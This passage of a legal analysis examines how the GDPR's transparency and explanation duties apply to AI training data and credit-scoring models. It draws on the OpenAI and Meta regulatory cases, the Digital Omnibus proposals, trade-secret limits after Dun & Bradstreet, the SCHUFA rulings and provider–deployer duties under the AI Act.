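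A controller that relies on the exemption must publish, so far as possible, the information it would otherwise have sent. If it cannot identify the people in its data, it should say so, and the CNIL recommends telling them what information they could provide to help the controller identify them.

The hardest item is the source. The CNIL distinguishes between a few sources and many:

| How the controller got the data | How precisely the CNIL wants it to name the sources |
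|---|---|
| From a few websites or data sets | Name them, unless there is a justified exception |
| From very many websites | Give categories, at least for the sites that pose the greatest risk, or name a few main or typical sources |
| By reusing a data set that someone else scraped | The same rules, and for riskier data sets a way to contact the original controller |
| Any scraping | Web addresses and collection dates are good practice, but the CNIL does not consider them compulsory |

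"Publicly available information on the internet" fails this test. The CNIL suggests categories such as professional social networks or specialised discussion forums, with the speciality named (health, for example). For the reviews, the lender could write: "Between January and March 2026 we copied reviews of small businesses from two websites, Example Reviews and Example Trades. We did not keep the reviewers' names or pseudonyms."

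According to the CNIL, the purpose of naming sources is to let people work out whether the processing affects them. Naming only categories serves that purpose poorly. Someone who has posted on a dozen health forums learns from "health forums" that a company may have copied their posts, but not which posts or from which forums. For a very large dataset, a short notice may not have room for more detail. A searchable list of domains on a second page would help more, and a developer that scraped the sites should be able to produce one. For general-purpose models, the AI Act's public summary of training content provides some of this information, but not all that the GDPR requires.

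### OpenAI and the people who never used ChatGPT

OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT mainly on public web pages. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after a fault on 20 March 2023 exposed some users' chat titles to others, and on 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training for users and non-users, offer ways to object and to have false data corrected or deleted, and agree with the Garante on an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

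The final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), concerned OpenAI's privacy policy as of 30 March 2023. The policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It covered people's use of the service but contained no information about training for either users or non-users.

OpenAI pointed to the policy's references to improving its services and conducting research. The Garante replied that online companies routinely mention improving their services, and that people would not connect this with something as new as training a generative model. OpenAI had also used a pop-up and two help articles, which the Garante considered useful additions to a proper notice but not a replacement for one.

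For non-users, OpenAI relied on more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016, some of which explained that it trained its models on public internet data. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for these publications. It also found OpenAI's defence contradictory, because if the company was a small research organisation that had not expected ChatGPT to become popular, the public was especially unlikely to have been reading its papers.

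The policy also did not say that OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for training, or what those interests were. In the Garante's view, this undermined people's ability to object. OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legitimate interests dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for the failures on transparency, legal basis and age checks together, and €320,000 was for not reporting the data breach to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million was for the information campaign, which OpenAI had run without the Garante's agreement and on too small a scale. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

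On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on OpenAI's appeal because the Garante had not been competent to make it. When a company's processing affects people in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally takes the lead. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, but the court held that the Garante should have transferred the pending case to Ireland, whatever the kind of infringement.

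OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, one of them on Articles 12, 13 and 14(5). The court accepted the first ground, on competence, and did not examine the others. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged infringements. The Garante has temporarily removed its decision from its website.

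The decision therefore has no legal force, but its reasoning about notices is still useful, and a commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) calls the findings difficult to contest on the merits. One weak point is that the Garante found a breach of Article 13, even though the scraped data about non-users fell under Article 14, and so did not analyse disproportionate effort. The result would probably have been the same, because a company that relies on that exemption must still publish a notice, and OpenAI's policy did not mention training.

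### Meta and the notice before training

Meta's plans reached the regulator earlier than OpenAI's did. According to a statement by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025), Meta told it in March 2024 that it intended to train its language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns, which *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (2025), on Iceland's official website Ísland.is, describes as being about the legal basis and a lack of transparency.

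Meta had meanwhile announced a privacy policy change, effective 26 June 2024. The campaign group noyb (2024) complained that the new policy allowed Meta to use the data of about 400 million people for an undefined "artificial intelligence technology". It asked the authorities to ban this use unless people consented. In June Meta told the DPC that it would pause its plans.

The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, which the Board issued in December 2024. Meta revised its plans and set 27 May 2025 as the new starting date. By then it had made several changes:

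- It notified all users specifically, in both 2024 and 2025.
- It made the objection form simpler, available inside the apps, and kept it open for more than a year.
- It gave people more notice, and told them that they could keep their posts out of training by making them private.
- It added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's output.

Other regulators were less satisfied. Euronews (2025) reported that the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had warned Facebook and Instagram users about the plan. Barczentewicz recounts in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* that Hamburg also began its own proceedings. A court challenge in Cologne failed to stop the training.

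The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked and said it would keep monitoring them. The case is still a useful model for timing, because people received a personal message and a working form before training began. LinkedIn went through a similar process, and the DPC says LinkedIn improved its notices before training was due to start in November 2025.

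The messages to users don't reach everyone concerned. A public post may name or show a neighbour who has never had an account, and Article 14 applies to the neighbour's data. Meta probably has no direct way to reach this person, so a public notice may be enough, but the neighbour has little reason to read Meta's privacy pages. Making the post private also protects the neighbour, who has no control over whether the user does so.

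### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contains several amendments to the GDPR that bear on these duties. Their effects differ a good deal.

| Provision | Now | Commission's proposal | Who might learn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(4) | Exempts the controller only if the person already has the information | Also exempts a business that is not "data-intensive" and has a clear, limited relationship with the person, if it can reasonably assume that the person knows who it is and why it uses the data | Customers of, say, a local craftsman |
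| Article 13(5), new | No exemption for disproportionate effort | Adds one for scientific research, with a public notice | People whose own data a researcher reuses |
| Article 12(5) | Controllers may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | Also covers people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data | People who use access requests in another dispute |
| Article 22 | A "right" that the CJEU reads as a prohibition with exceptions | States when automated decisions are allowed, and lets a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it | Nobody directly, since the duty to explain the logic stays |
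| Article 88c, new | Developers may rely on legitimate interests if they pass the general test | Confirms this for AI, and calls for enhanced transparency and an unconditional right to object | Nobody, on paper |

The lender could not use the exemption in the new Article 13(4), because it handles a great deal of data and the exemption would not apply to anyone who makes automated decisions under Article 22, passes data on to other recipients or carries out high-risk processing. The exemption also does not fit a small business that starts training a model on its customers' data. Customers who know that a bicycle workshop keeps their address to return a bicycle cannot be assumed to know about the model.

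The research exemption could matter more to people whose data is used for training. Article 13 has no exception for disproportionate effort, so the lender could not rely on one for its old application forms. The exemption would add one for research. An ordinary credit model is hardly scientific research, but an AI company could argue that its work qualifies, especially under the broad definition of research that the Commission also proposed.

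The change to Article 12(5) may matter most to refused applicants. A lender might argue that someone who requests their data to challenge a loan refusal has a purpose other than data protection, because they also want a loan. That argument should fail, since the request would still let the applicant check whether the data are correct, but it would give lenders a new reason to delay.

The new AI article would not remove any notice requirement. It would also let past borrowers object without giving reasons, which they have to do today. The dispute is about whether it would make using their data too easy.

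In a joint opinion adopted in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, saw no need for a special rule, since developers can already rely on legitimate interests where they meet the conditions. They also urged the legislators not to adopt the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition could have affected notices more than any of the exemptions, because controllers need not tell people about data that no longer count as personal.

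The Council's first draft, also from February 2026, similarly dropped the changes to the definition of personal data, the definition of scientific research and Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi does not list Article 13(4) among the deletions. The Council's position of 21 October 2026 (document 14756/26) keeps the current definition of personal data and, as White notes, adds standards for pseudonymisation. If it also follows the February draft on the definition of research, AI companies would find it harder to use the new exemption.

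The Council kept the idea of an AI rule. Its Article 88 bis would let developers and users of AI systems process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed, and the rule would settle the dispute in their favour.

Supporters see that certainty as the main benefit. They also point to the GDPR's costs. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites a claim by Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president, that the law has raised European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with American ones. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, thought an earlier Council draft gave up too much of the Commission's plan. Its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* called the draft a step in entirely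 the wrong direction.

Critics see a general licence for AI companies. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems said that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". After the Council's vote, noyb's *AI* (2026) criticised "massive loopholes for AI". In member states' March comments, the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia instead objected that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

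Schrems overstates what the Commission's text would allow, because people's interests could still outweigh the developer's. But a right to object only helps people who know that someone is using their data. A past borrower who can be reached by e-mail would benefit from an unconditional right to object. Someone whose forum posts a developer scraped would often have only a public notice listing website categories, and the proposal's call for "enhanced transparency" specifies nothing better. A central register where people could object once, for all developers, would help those whose data was scraped more than another general notice.

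The text may still change. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the camps in the European Parliament still disagreed widely, and Parliament does not expect to adopt its position before February 2027. The lender that wants to train its new model in March will therefore have to send its e-mails under the current rules.

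## Can trade secrets justify withholding information about the data?

The lender admits in its specimen notices that some of its income figures are probably too high, that it knows little about young businesses, and that its model would refuse 14% of self-employed borrowers who repay. A competitor could use that last figure to advertise to the good customers the lender turns away. The lender may therefore want to call such information a trade secret and leave it out.

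### What makes information a trade secret

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, protects businesses against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Under Article 2(1), information has to meet three conditions to count as a trade secret:

- It is secret. People who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it, at least not in its exact combination.
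- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The business that controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A lender's collection of 100,000 loan records can be secret even though each borrower knows the details of their own loan, because nobody outside the lender knows them all. Under recital 14 of the Trade Secrets Directive, the commercial value may be only potential, but trivial information does not count. Recital 2 mentions information about customers and suppliers, so protection extends beyond inventions and software.

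Embarrassing information is harder to classify. According to recital 14, information has commercial value if disclosing it would probably harm the holder's business interests, and a lender could argue that this covers a poor error rate. That argument would make almost any evidence of a fault a trade secret. But the recital also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a lender hardly has one in hiding from applicants that its model treats them worse than others. Its interest in keeping the same error rate from a competitor, who could learn something useful about the market from it, is easier to defend.

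Even if the information is a genuine trade secret, the Trade Secrets Directive gives the lender no defence against a duty under the GDPR. Any limit on that duty has to come from the GDPR itself. Article 3(2) of the directive makes disclosing a secret lawful where EU or national law requires it. Article 1(2) leaves intact any rules that oblige businesses, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. Under Recital 35, the directive should not affect people's rights under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, especially the right of access. The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive, and references to it now count as references to the GDPR.

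### Does the protection extend to privacy notices?

The GDPR mentions trade secrets only in recital 63, which concerns access requests. Under that recital, the right of access should not adversely affect the rights of others, "including trade secrets or intellectual property", but this should not lead to a refusal of all information. Article 15(4) protects "the rights and freedoms of others" when someone asks for a copy of their data, but Articles 13 and 14 contain no similar provision.

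A lender that wants a shorter notice can argue that Articles 13, 14 and 15 should be read consistently, since they describe the logic involved in the same words and the CJEU treats them as a whole. It would be odd if the lender could withhold a detail from a refused applicant who requests access but had to publish it on its website, where every competitor can read it. The lender can also point to recital 4, under which data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including the freedom to conduct a business.

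The text of Articles 13 and 14 does not support withholding information to protect trade secrets. Article 14 has an exemption for professional secrecy, but neither article has one for trade secrets, and a recital cannot add one. A member state that wants to protect trade secrets in notices can pass a law under Article 23 restricting the duty to inform, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

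A further, practical objection is that readers would not know when a lender had left something out of a notice. When a lender refuses part of an access request, the applicant knows that something is missing and can complain. But nobody reviews a notice before the lender publishes it, so the lender would be the only judge of its own trade secret claim.

The arguments against an exception seem stronger, though the practical difference is smaller than it looks. A notice has to give "meaningful information" in general terms, so the lender can describe a calculation without revealing the exact formula. But the lender cannot use secrecy to justify omitting a required item, such as the source of the credit agency's data. Regulators also enforce the notice duty separately from the right of access. In a decision published by noyb (2025), the Austrian data protection authority found that a credit agency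 had breached both Article 14(2)(g) and Article 22 when it calculated a man's score and passed it on.

### The procedure the CJEU requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the credit assessor D&B refused to explain CK's score further, citing a trade secret. Under Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act, people as a rule had no right of access if access would endanger a business or trade secret.

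The CJEU ruled that the GDPR precludes such a rule. Whether a secret outweighs a person's right of access depends on the case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. For the lender and its refused applicant, the judgment leads to the following steps:

1. The lender gives the applicant everything that it does not consider secret. It may not refuse the whole request.
2. It looks for a way to convey the rest without revealing the secret, because the Court wants controllers to choose such means wherever possible.
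3. It hands whatever it still wants to withhold to the supervisory authority or the court.
4. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

The third step exposes the lender to little risk, because Article 54 of the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave, and the authority could demand the information anyway.

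The Court did not specify when the third step begins. Read literally, the ruling applies as soon as a controller considers something secret, so the lender would have to send the authority a file for every request it answers only in part. It makes more sense for the lender to wait until the applicant complains or sues. But this only works if the lender tells the applicant what kind of information it is withholding. It would be enough to say, "We have not given you our error rates for separate groups of borrowers, because we consider them a trade secret."

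The Court also did not answer the Vienna court's question about the applicant's rights while the authority or court examines the material. The applicant would have to argue for the disclosure of something they cannot see. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive lets a court limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. That rule does not directly apply to an applicant's claim under the GDPR, but a court could take a similar approach, if national procedure allows it, and show the material to the applicant's lawyer or an expert who must keep it confidential.

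Consumer organisations could fill a similar role. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) recommended in *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* that where scoring becomes too complex for individuals to follow, at least consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations should be able to understand it, not only the authorities.

### A staff register and other people's scores

The CJEU took the idea of showing disputed information to a judge from its 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB*. A builder had sued for payment for an office building, and the customer replied that the builder's staff had worked fewer hours than the builder claimed. The customer wanted to see the electronic staff register, which Swedish law requires for tax inspections. The register contained the personal data of workers who had no part in the dispute.

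The Court held that the judge had to consider the workers' interests as well as those of the two companies. The judge should first ask whether less intrusive evidence, such as the testimony of selected witnesses, would be enough. If not, the judge could replace names with codes, limit public access to the file, or forbid the parties to use the data for anything else. To weigh these interests "in full knowledge of the facts", the judge could demand to see the data first and then release all or part of them. The Swedish Supreme Court later ordered the disclosure of the register with the workers' identity numbers blacked out.

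In CK's case, the CJEU extended this method from courts to supervisory authorities, and from other people's data to trade secrets. The case involved other people's data as well as trade secrets because the expert in Vienna wanted D&B to provide other people's scores too.

The expert reasoned that CK could not check the explanation of her score without other people's data and results. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that its model uses only type of work, the share of income spent on repayments, and missed payments. If another applicant with the same three values received an estimate of 9% instead of 16.8%, the explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

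Such a list could identify people even without their names. A regulator can make the comparison without showing the applicant the list, then report whether the explanation was accurate. The applicant has to trust the regulator, but this is much better than trusting the lender.

### The German ruling of 2014

Before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) protected trade secrets in a general way. In January 2014 it decided a case brought by a woman who had failed to get finance for a car because the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied wrong information about her. She was entitled to know which data about her SCHUFA had stored and used for the score, but not how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court counted the following as part of the secret score formula:

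- general values used in the calculation, such as statistics
- the weight of each element
- the way SCHUFA formed any comparison groups

*I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, a University of Oldenburg interview with the legal scholar Jürgen Taeger, shows some of the puzzlement this caused. The interviewer asks why the formula deserved so much protection.

The BGH's ruling protected SCHUFA's statistics and comparison groups as well as its formula. SCHUFA gets those statistics and groups from other people's past behaviour, so the ruling in effect made secret almost everything it had learned from its equivalent of training data. An applicant who suspected that SCHUFA compared self-employed people with the wrong group could not find out whether it did.

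Little of this still holds after the CJEU's judgment. People still have no general right to the formula, but the weights matter to the extent that they show how a person's data led to the result. It is least clear whether people must be told about comparison groups, because these may fall outside the "logic involved". If they fall within it, an agency can no longer rely on a general rule that they are secret and has to justify secrecy in each case.

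### How courts and regulators have applied the 2025 judgment

The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide how much CK may see. Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers within two weeks of the judgment to make scoring companies aware of it.

German regional courts disagreed at first. In April 2025, LG München II (2025) held that a credit agency could rely on Article 15(4) to keep its algorithm secret. The court gave this only as an additional reason, because it had also found no automated decision within Article 22. Its position is compatible with the CJEU's judgment if it covers only the formula, but not if it also excuses an agency from explaining the result.

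Later that month, LG Bayreuth ruled against SCHUFA in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A series of banks had refused a woman loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. SCHUFA referred to its trade secret in general terms. The court ordered it to state, for each item of her data, what her score would have been without that item. Where several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and give the score without the whole group. Otherwise an agency could truthfully report that none of five late payments mattered by itself, even if together they lowered the score.

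The Bayreuth court saw its order as a compromise. The woman had asked for the method of calculation and its parameters, but the court gave her less to respect SCHUFA's interests. It reasoned that a mathematical derivation would be useless to her but valuable to anyone who wanted to copy the system, whereas nobody could rebuild the system from scores with one item left out. It also thought that SCHUFA's market position depended less on its software than on the many companies that regularly send it data.

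The reasoning about rebuilding works for a model with hundreds of inputs but not for a very simple one, as the lender's own reply to its refused applicant shows. Anyone who knows the general type of the model can convert each estimate p back into the sum z with z = ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Case in the lender's reply | Estimate | z | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 16.8% | −1.60 | Starting point |
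| No missed payment | 10.0% | −2.20 | One missed payment adds 0.6 |
| Repayments at 16% of income instead of 30% | 11.7% | −2.02 | 0.42 / 0.14 = 3 for the repayment share |
| Employee | 13.0% | −1.90 | Self-employment adds 0.3 |

By subtracting the three effects from −1.60, the competitor gets the constant, −3.4, and so has the complete formula. The lender would still have to give the explanation, because a formula with three ordinary inputs is worth little to a competitor. The lender's more valuable asset is the set of loans from which it got the formula's four numbers.

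At the end of 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided the case that had led to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the ruling concerned a score of 85.96% and SCHUFA's failure to explain the factors and weights behind it. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the court found abstract or general information insufficient and required an explanation of the individual score. Hesse's data protection commissioner must now act against SCHUFA but may choose how.

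The BGH returned to the subject in October 2026, in four cases about letters that SCHUFA had sent in 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the cases. A man received a table of all the scores that SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months, with risk ratings for types of data such as earlier payment problems and the length of his credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his claim to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, but the higher court in Dresden partly granted it.

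The BGH set aside the Dresden rulings and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that SCHUFA does not have to explain every score it calculates, only one that was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a refused contract. The person has to prove that the score was decisive, but the courts will presume it was if SCHUFA sent the score to a company that made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. Where the right to an explanation exists, tables like those of 2023 are not enough. The Dresden court must decide how much detail SCHUFA has to give, and any claim to secrecy will matter to that decision.

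Pfitzer thinks the ruling makes the burden of proof much lighter, while Nicolas, in a headline, calls it a decision in favour of the data collectors. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that it sets a dangerous course. The ruling does not help someone who wants to understand their score before they apply for a flat, because nobody has refused them anything yet.

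According to gesetzefinden.at (2026), a site with Austrian legal texts, Austria's highest administrative court held on 11 June 2026 that people have a right to an explanation of the logic only where there is a decision under Article 22, though a score counts as one if it plays a decisive part in someone else's decision. Agencies have good reason to argue that Article 22 does not apply, because they then do not have to explain the logic at all, whereas secrecy can at most reduce an explanation.

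SCHUFA has introduced a new score and stated the twelve criteria it uses. This will make it harder for other credit agencies to argue that they could not survive in the market if they disclosed their own criteria.

### Which facts about the lender's data could be secret?

Courts have not ruled on most of the facts in a description of training and test data. The following table therefore applies the directive's definition and the CJEU's balancing to the lender, and a court might weigh some items differently. It assumes that the applicant would otherwise be entitled to the information, which is uncertain for much of the training and test data.

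| Information | How strong is the claim to secrecy? | A coarser statement that would still help the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of input data | Weak. All lenders look at income and debts, and applicants must be able to understand which of their data the lender used. | Unnecessary for ordinary inputs. For an unusual one: "how long you take to answer the question about income", without the method of measuring it |
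| Sources | Weak. Article 14 requires the source of data about the person. | For the training data: "our own loans and those of a lender we took over" |
| Names of suppliers | Weak if the supplier provided data about the applicant, moderate if it provided only training data | "Anonymised loans from two other banks in this country" |
| Collection period | Weak. A competitor gains almost nothing from it. | "2019 to 2022, mostly during the pandemic" |
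| Size of the data split | Weak, or moderate if exact figures reveal the lender's market share | "About 70,000 loans, 2% of them to self-employed people" |
| Quality checks | Weak for the faults found, strong for methods of detecting fraud | "Income was missing for a quarter of the self-employed borrowers, and we filled in an average figure" |
| Error rates by group | Moderate. A competitor could look for customers in the groups that the model misjudges. | "It wrongly refuses self-employed people more than twice as often as borrowers in general" |
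| Derived variables | None for the ratio of debts to income, strong for an original calculation | "A measure of how much your income varies from month to month. Yours is high, which raised your estimated risk." |
| The data set itself | Strong. It was expensive to build, and it contains other people's data. | Totals and a description, with inspection by the authority or court if necessary |

A lender may have a good trade secret reason not to reveal which bank sold it anonymised loan records, and a refused applicant has little use for the bank's name. But the applicant needs the name of the credit agency that reported a missed payment, because only the agency can correct its record. The lender can keep the price and terms of either contract secret without affecting anyone's rights.

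Error rates by group are the most difficult item. If competitors learn that the lender's model would refuse 40 of 282 good self-employed borrowers, they know there is business to win. However, they can't identify those borrowers from the figure, and it stops being useful to them once the lender improves the model. For the applicant, it may be the only evidence that the estimate is too high. A court weighing these interests should usually order the lender to disclose at least the coarser statement. The lender could still withhold results for narrow groups, such as self-employed people in one district, because competitors could learn more from them.

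A lender must disclose the value of a variable it derives from an applicant's data, but may keep some details of the calculation secret. Suppose it measures how much a person's income varies over 18 months, leaving out the two best months, because its developers found that this predicts default particularly well. The resulting value is the applicant's personal data, so the applicant can obtain it. The applicant also needs to know that it is based on 18 months of income, both to understand it and to spot errors, such as a wrong figure for March. The lender can keep the exclusion of the two best months secret unless the applicant has reason to think that it distorts the result. A seasonal business that earns most of its money in July and December would have such a reason, and the regulator could then check the calculation.

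The lender's trade secret claim is strong only for the data set as a whole. A past borrower's own training record isn't a trade secret, because the borrower supplied most of it. If the lender replaced an "unknown" income with €2,900, the borrower is entitled to see that too.

Under the directive, a combination of facts can be secret even when the individual facts are not, so a lender could object that a competitor might combine many harmless statements. The lender then has to explain what a competitor could do with the combination, and it can usually solve the problem by rounding a few numbers. For each item it withholds, it should record why the item is valuable, who has access to it and what it will tell the applicant instead, because an authority will ask for this. A lender that has already e-mailed the figures to many of its staff and several consultants will find it difficult to show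 that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

### Would applicants game the model?

SCHUFA has long argued that keeping its formula secret protects it against manipulation as well as competitors. In 2018, campaigners asked people to donate their credit reports so that analysts could work out how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA called the campaign misleading and a threat to security and data protection.

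This worry has some basis. From the lender's explanation, the refused applicant knows that cutting repayments from 30% to 16% of income would be enough. The applicant's brother could pay off one of the applicant's bank loans, which has instalments of €420 a month, and the applicant could promise to pay him the same amount instead. On paper, repayments would fall from €900 to €480 a month, and the estimate would drop from 16.8% to 11.7%. The lender would then grant the loan, although the applicant's real burden had not changed.

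But the applicant could have guessed without an explanation that debts count against them, and a lender that fears hidden private loans can ask about them. An applicant who really pays off a loan is a better risk. The LG Bayreuth treated this as a benefit, because people who know what lowers their score can avoid it. The worry is most justified for inputs that people can easily change without changing their risk, such as the time they take to fill in a form. Secrecy is a poor solution there, since a model that depends on such inputs will fail as soon as people guess them.

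Facts about the training and test data give applicants much less to manipulate. Applicants can't improve their estimate by knowing that the loans date from 2019 to 2022 or that the lender counts payments more than 90 days overdue as a default. An applicant who learns that the model gives self-employed people less favourable estimates might pretend to be an employee, but the lender can ask for payslips.

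Fraud detection is different because fraudsters may be the people who study the explanation most carefully. If a lender reveals that it blocks applications from a phone that has been used for more than three others that week, fraudsters can stay within the limit. The lender therefore has a strong case for keeping the number secret, but it still has to deal with honest applicants, such as a family of five who share a phone. It could tell them that it refused the application because several others had come from the same device, and show the exact limit only to the regulator. That would give the family enough information to explain that they share a phone.

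## How does the organisation that decides get this information from the model's maker?

The lender's own developers tested its model, so its specimen notice could state that the model was wrong about 48 of 300 self-employed borrowers. The lender might instead license a finished model from a software company that trained and tested it on 100,000 loans from several other banks. It would run the software on its own computers and enter the applicant's details. It would still owe the applicant a notice and, after a refusal, an explanation, but the facts about the loans would be in the software company's files.

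### Who is responsible for which data?

The controller is whoever actually makes the decisions about the data, whatever the contract says, and it can be one company during training and another once the model is in use. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that the controller at the training stage informs people about the training data, and the controller of the finished system informs people about its use. A company that handles personal data only on a controller's behalf is a "processor".

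| Arrangement | Controller for the training | Controller for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a model from the lender's loans, on the lender's instructions | The lender, with the developer as its processor | The lender |
| A software company builds a model from other banks' loans and licenses it to the lender | The software company | The lender |
| The lender and another bank pool their loans to build a model for both | Both banks jointly | Each bank for its own applicants |
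| A credit agency calculates scores, and the lender relies on them | The agency | The agency for the score, the lender for the refusal |

When a developer works on the lender's instructions, Article 28(3) requires a contract under which the developer (the processor) helps the lender (the controller) answer people's requests and provides the information needed to show that the developer meets its own duties. The Article does not mention error rates or the origin of training data, so the lender should add them to the contract. Two banks that pool their loans must agree under Article 26 which of them informs whom, and tell people the essence of the agreement, but a borrower can still turn to either bank.

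Getting this information is harder when the lender licenses the model. The software company never handles the applicant's data, so it is neither a controller nor a processor of that data, and the GDPR gives the lender no right to see the company's records. The applicant cannot demand an explanation from the company either. If the company ran the model on its own servers for the lender, it would be the lender's processor. If it also kept applicants' data to improve the model for other customers, it would be a controller for that use and would have to give the applicants its own notice.

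### What should the lender ask for?

Articles 13 and 14 contain no exemption for a controller whose supplier will not answer questions. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the GDPR's principles, including transparency and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency was responsible for the score, but when a lender uses a licensed model there is no agency, so the lender is responsible for the score.

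The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models gives another reason to ask about the loans. It says a company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer built it lawfully, at least where the model still contains personal data.

The lender also needs a way to explain how the model used this applicant's data and, on the wide reading of the "logic involved", facts such as the test results for self-employed people. It is easier to get both before signing the contract than after the first complaint, when the lender has a month to reply and the software company has no reason to hurry. The contract could say:

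> Before we start using any version of the model, you will send us a description of its training, validation and test data and its error rates for each group you tested, including self-employed people. We may pass this information on to applicants and authorities. If you consider any of it a trade secret, you will also give us a version we can publish. We may run the model as often as we need to explain a decision, and you will keep each version available to us for three years after we stop using it. If an authority or court wants to see something you have not shown us, you will send it to them directly.

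The lender needs the old versions because, if the software company replaces the model in June, the lender cannot use the new one to explain a refusal from May. The last sentence is there because the CJEU requires a lender to hand disputed trade secrets to an authority or court, which it cannot do if it has never seen them.

A small lender may be unable to negotiate such a clause. It can get some of this information by running the model on its own past loans, after telling those borrowers that it will do so. But if only 60 of them were self-employed and the model errs on ten, the true error rate for self-employed borrowers could be from about 7% to 26%. The test also would not show where the training loans came from or how old they were. If the licence does not let the lender rerun the model with changed inputs, the lender should not use it for automated decisions, because it may be unable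 to give the explanation that the CJEU requires.

### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places most of its duties for high-risk AI systems on the "provider", which develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The "deployer" uses the system and has fewer duties. Here the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that commissions a model and uses it under its own name is both, so it has to keep the provider's records itself.

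Systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk under Annex III, except those for detecting financial fraud. The lender's old three-input formula uses logistic regression and may not count as AI, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of that method. Suppose the licensed model has hundreds of inputs and clearly counts as AI.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also consider where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how it labelled and cleaned them, what it assumes they measure, and what is missing. These checks would probably have exposed the main faults in the lender's own loan data, such as the unchecked incomes from car dealers and the filled-in €2,900. But Article 10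 does not require the provider to tell applicants any of this.

The provider records the results in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a description of where the data sets came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It also requires information about the validation and test data, signed test reports, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. Under Article 11, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the documentation gives national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that check products) what they need to assess compliance. But providers of credit systems assess themselves, so perhaps nobody outside the software company will read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

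The lender gets instructions for use, which must state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training, validation and test data. If the software company bought part of the model from another supplier, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them on the information the company needs, with an exception for most free and open-source components.

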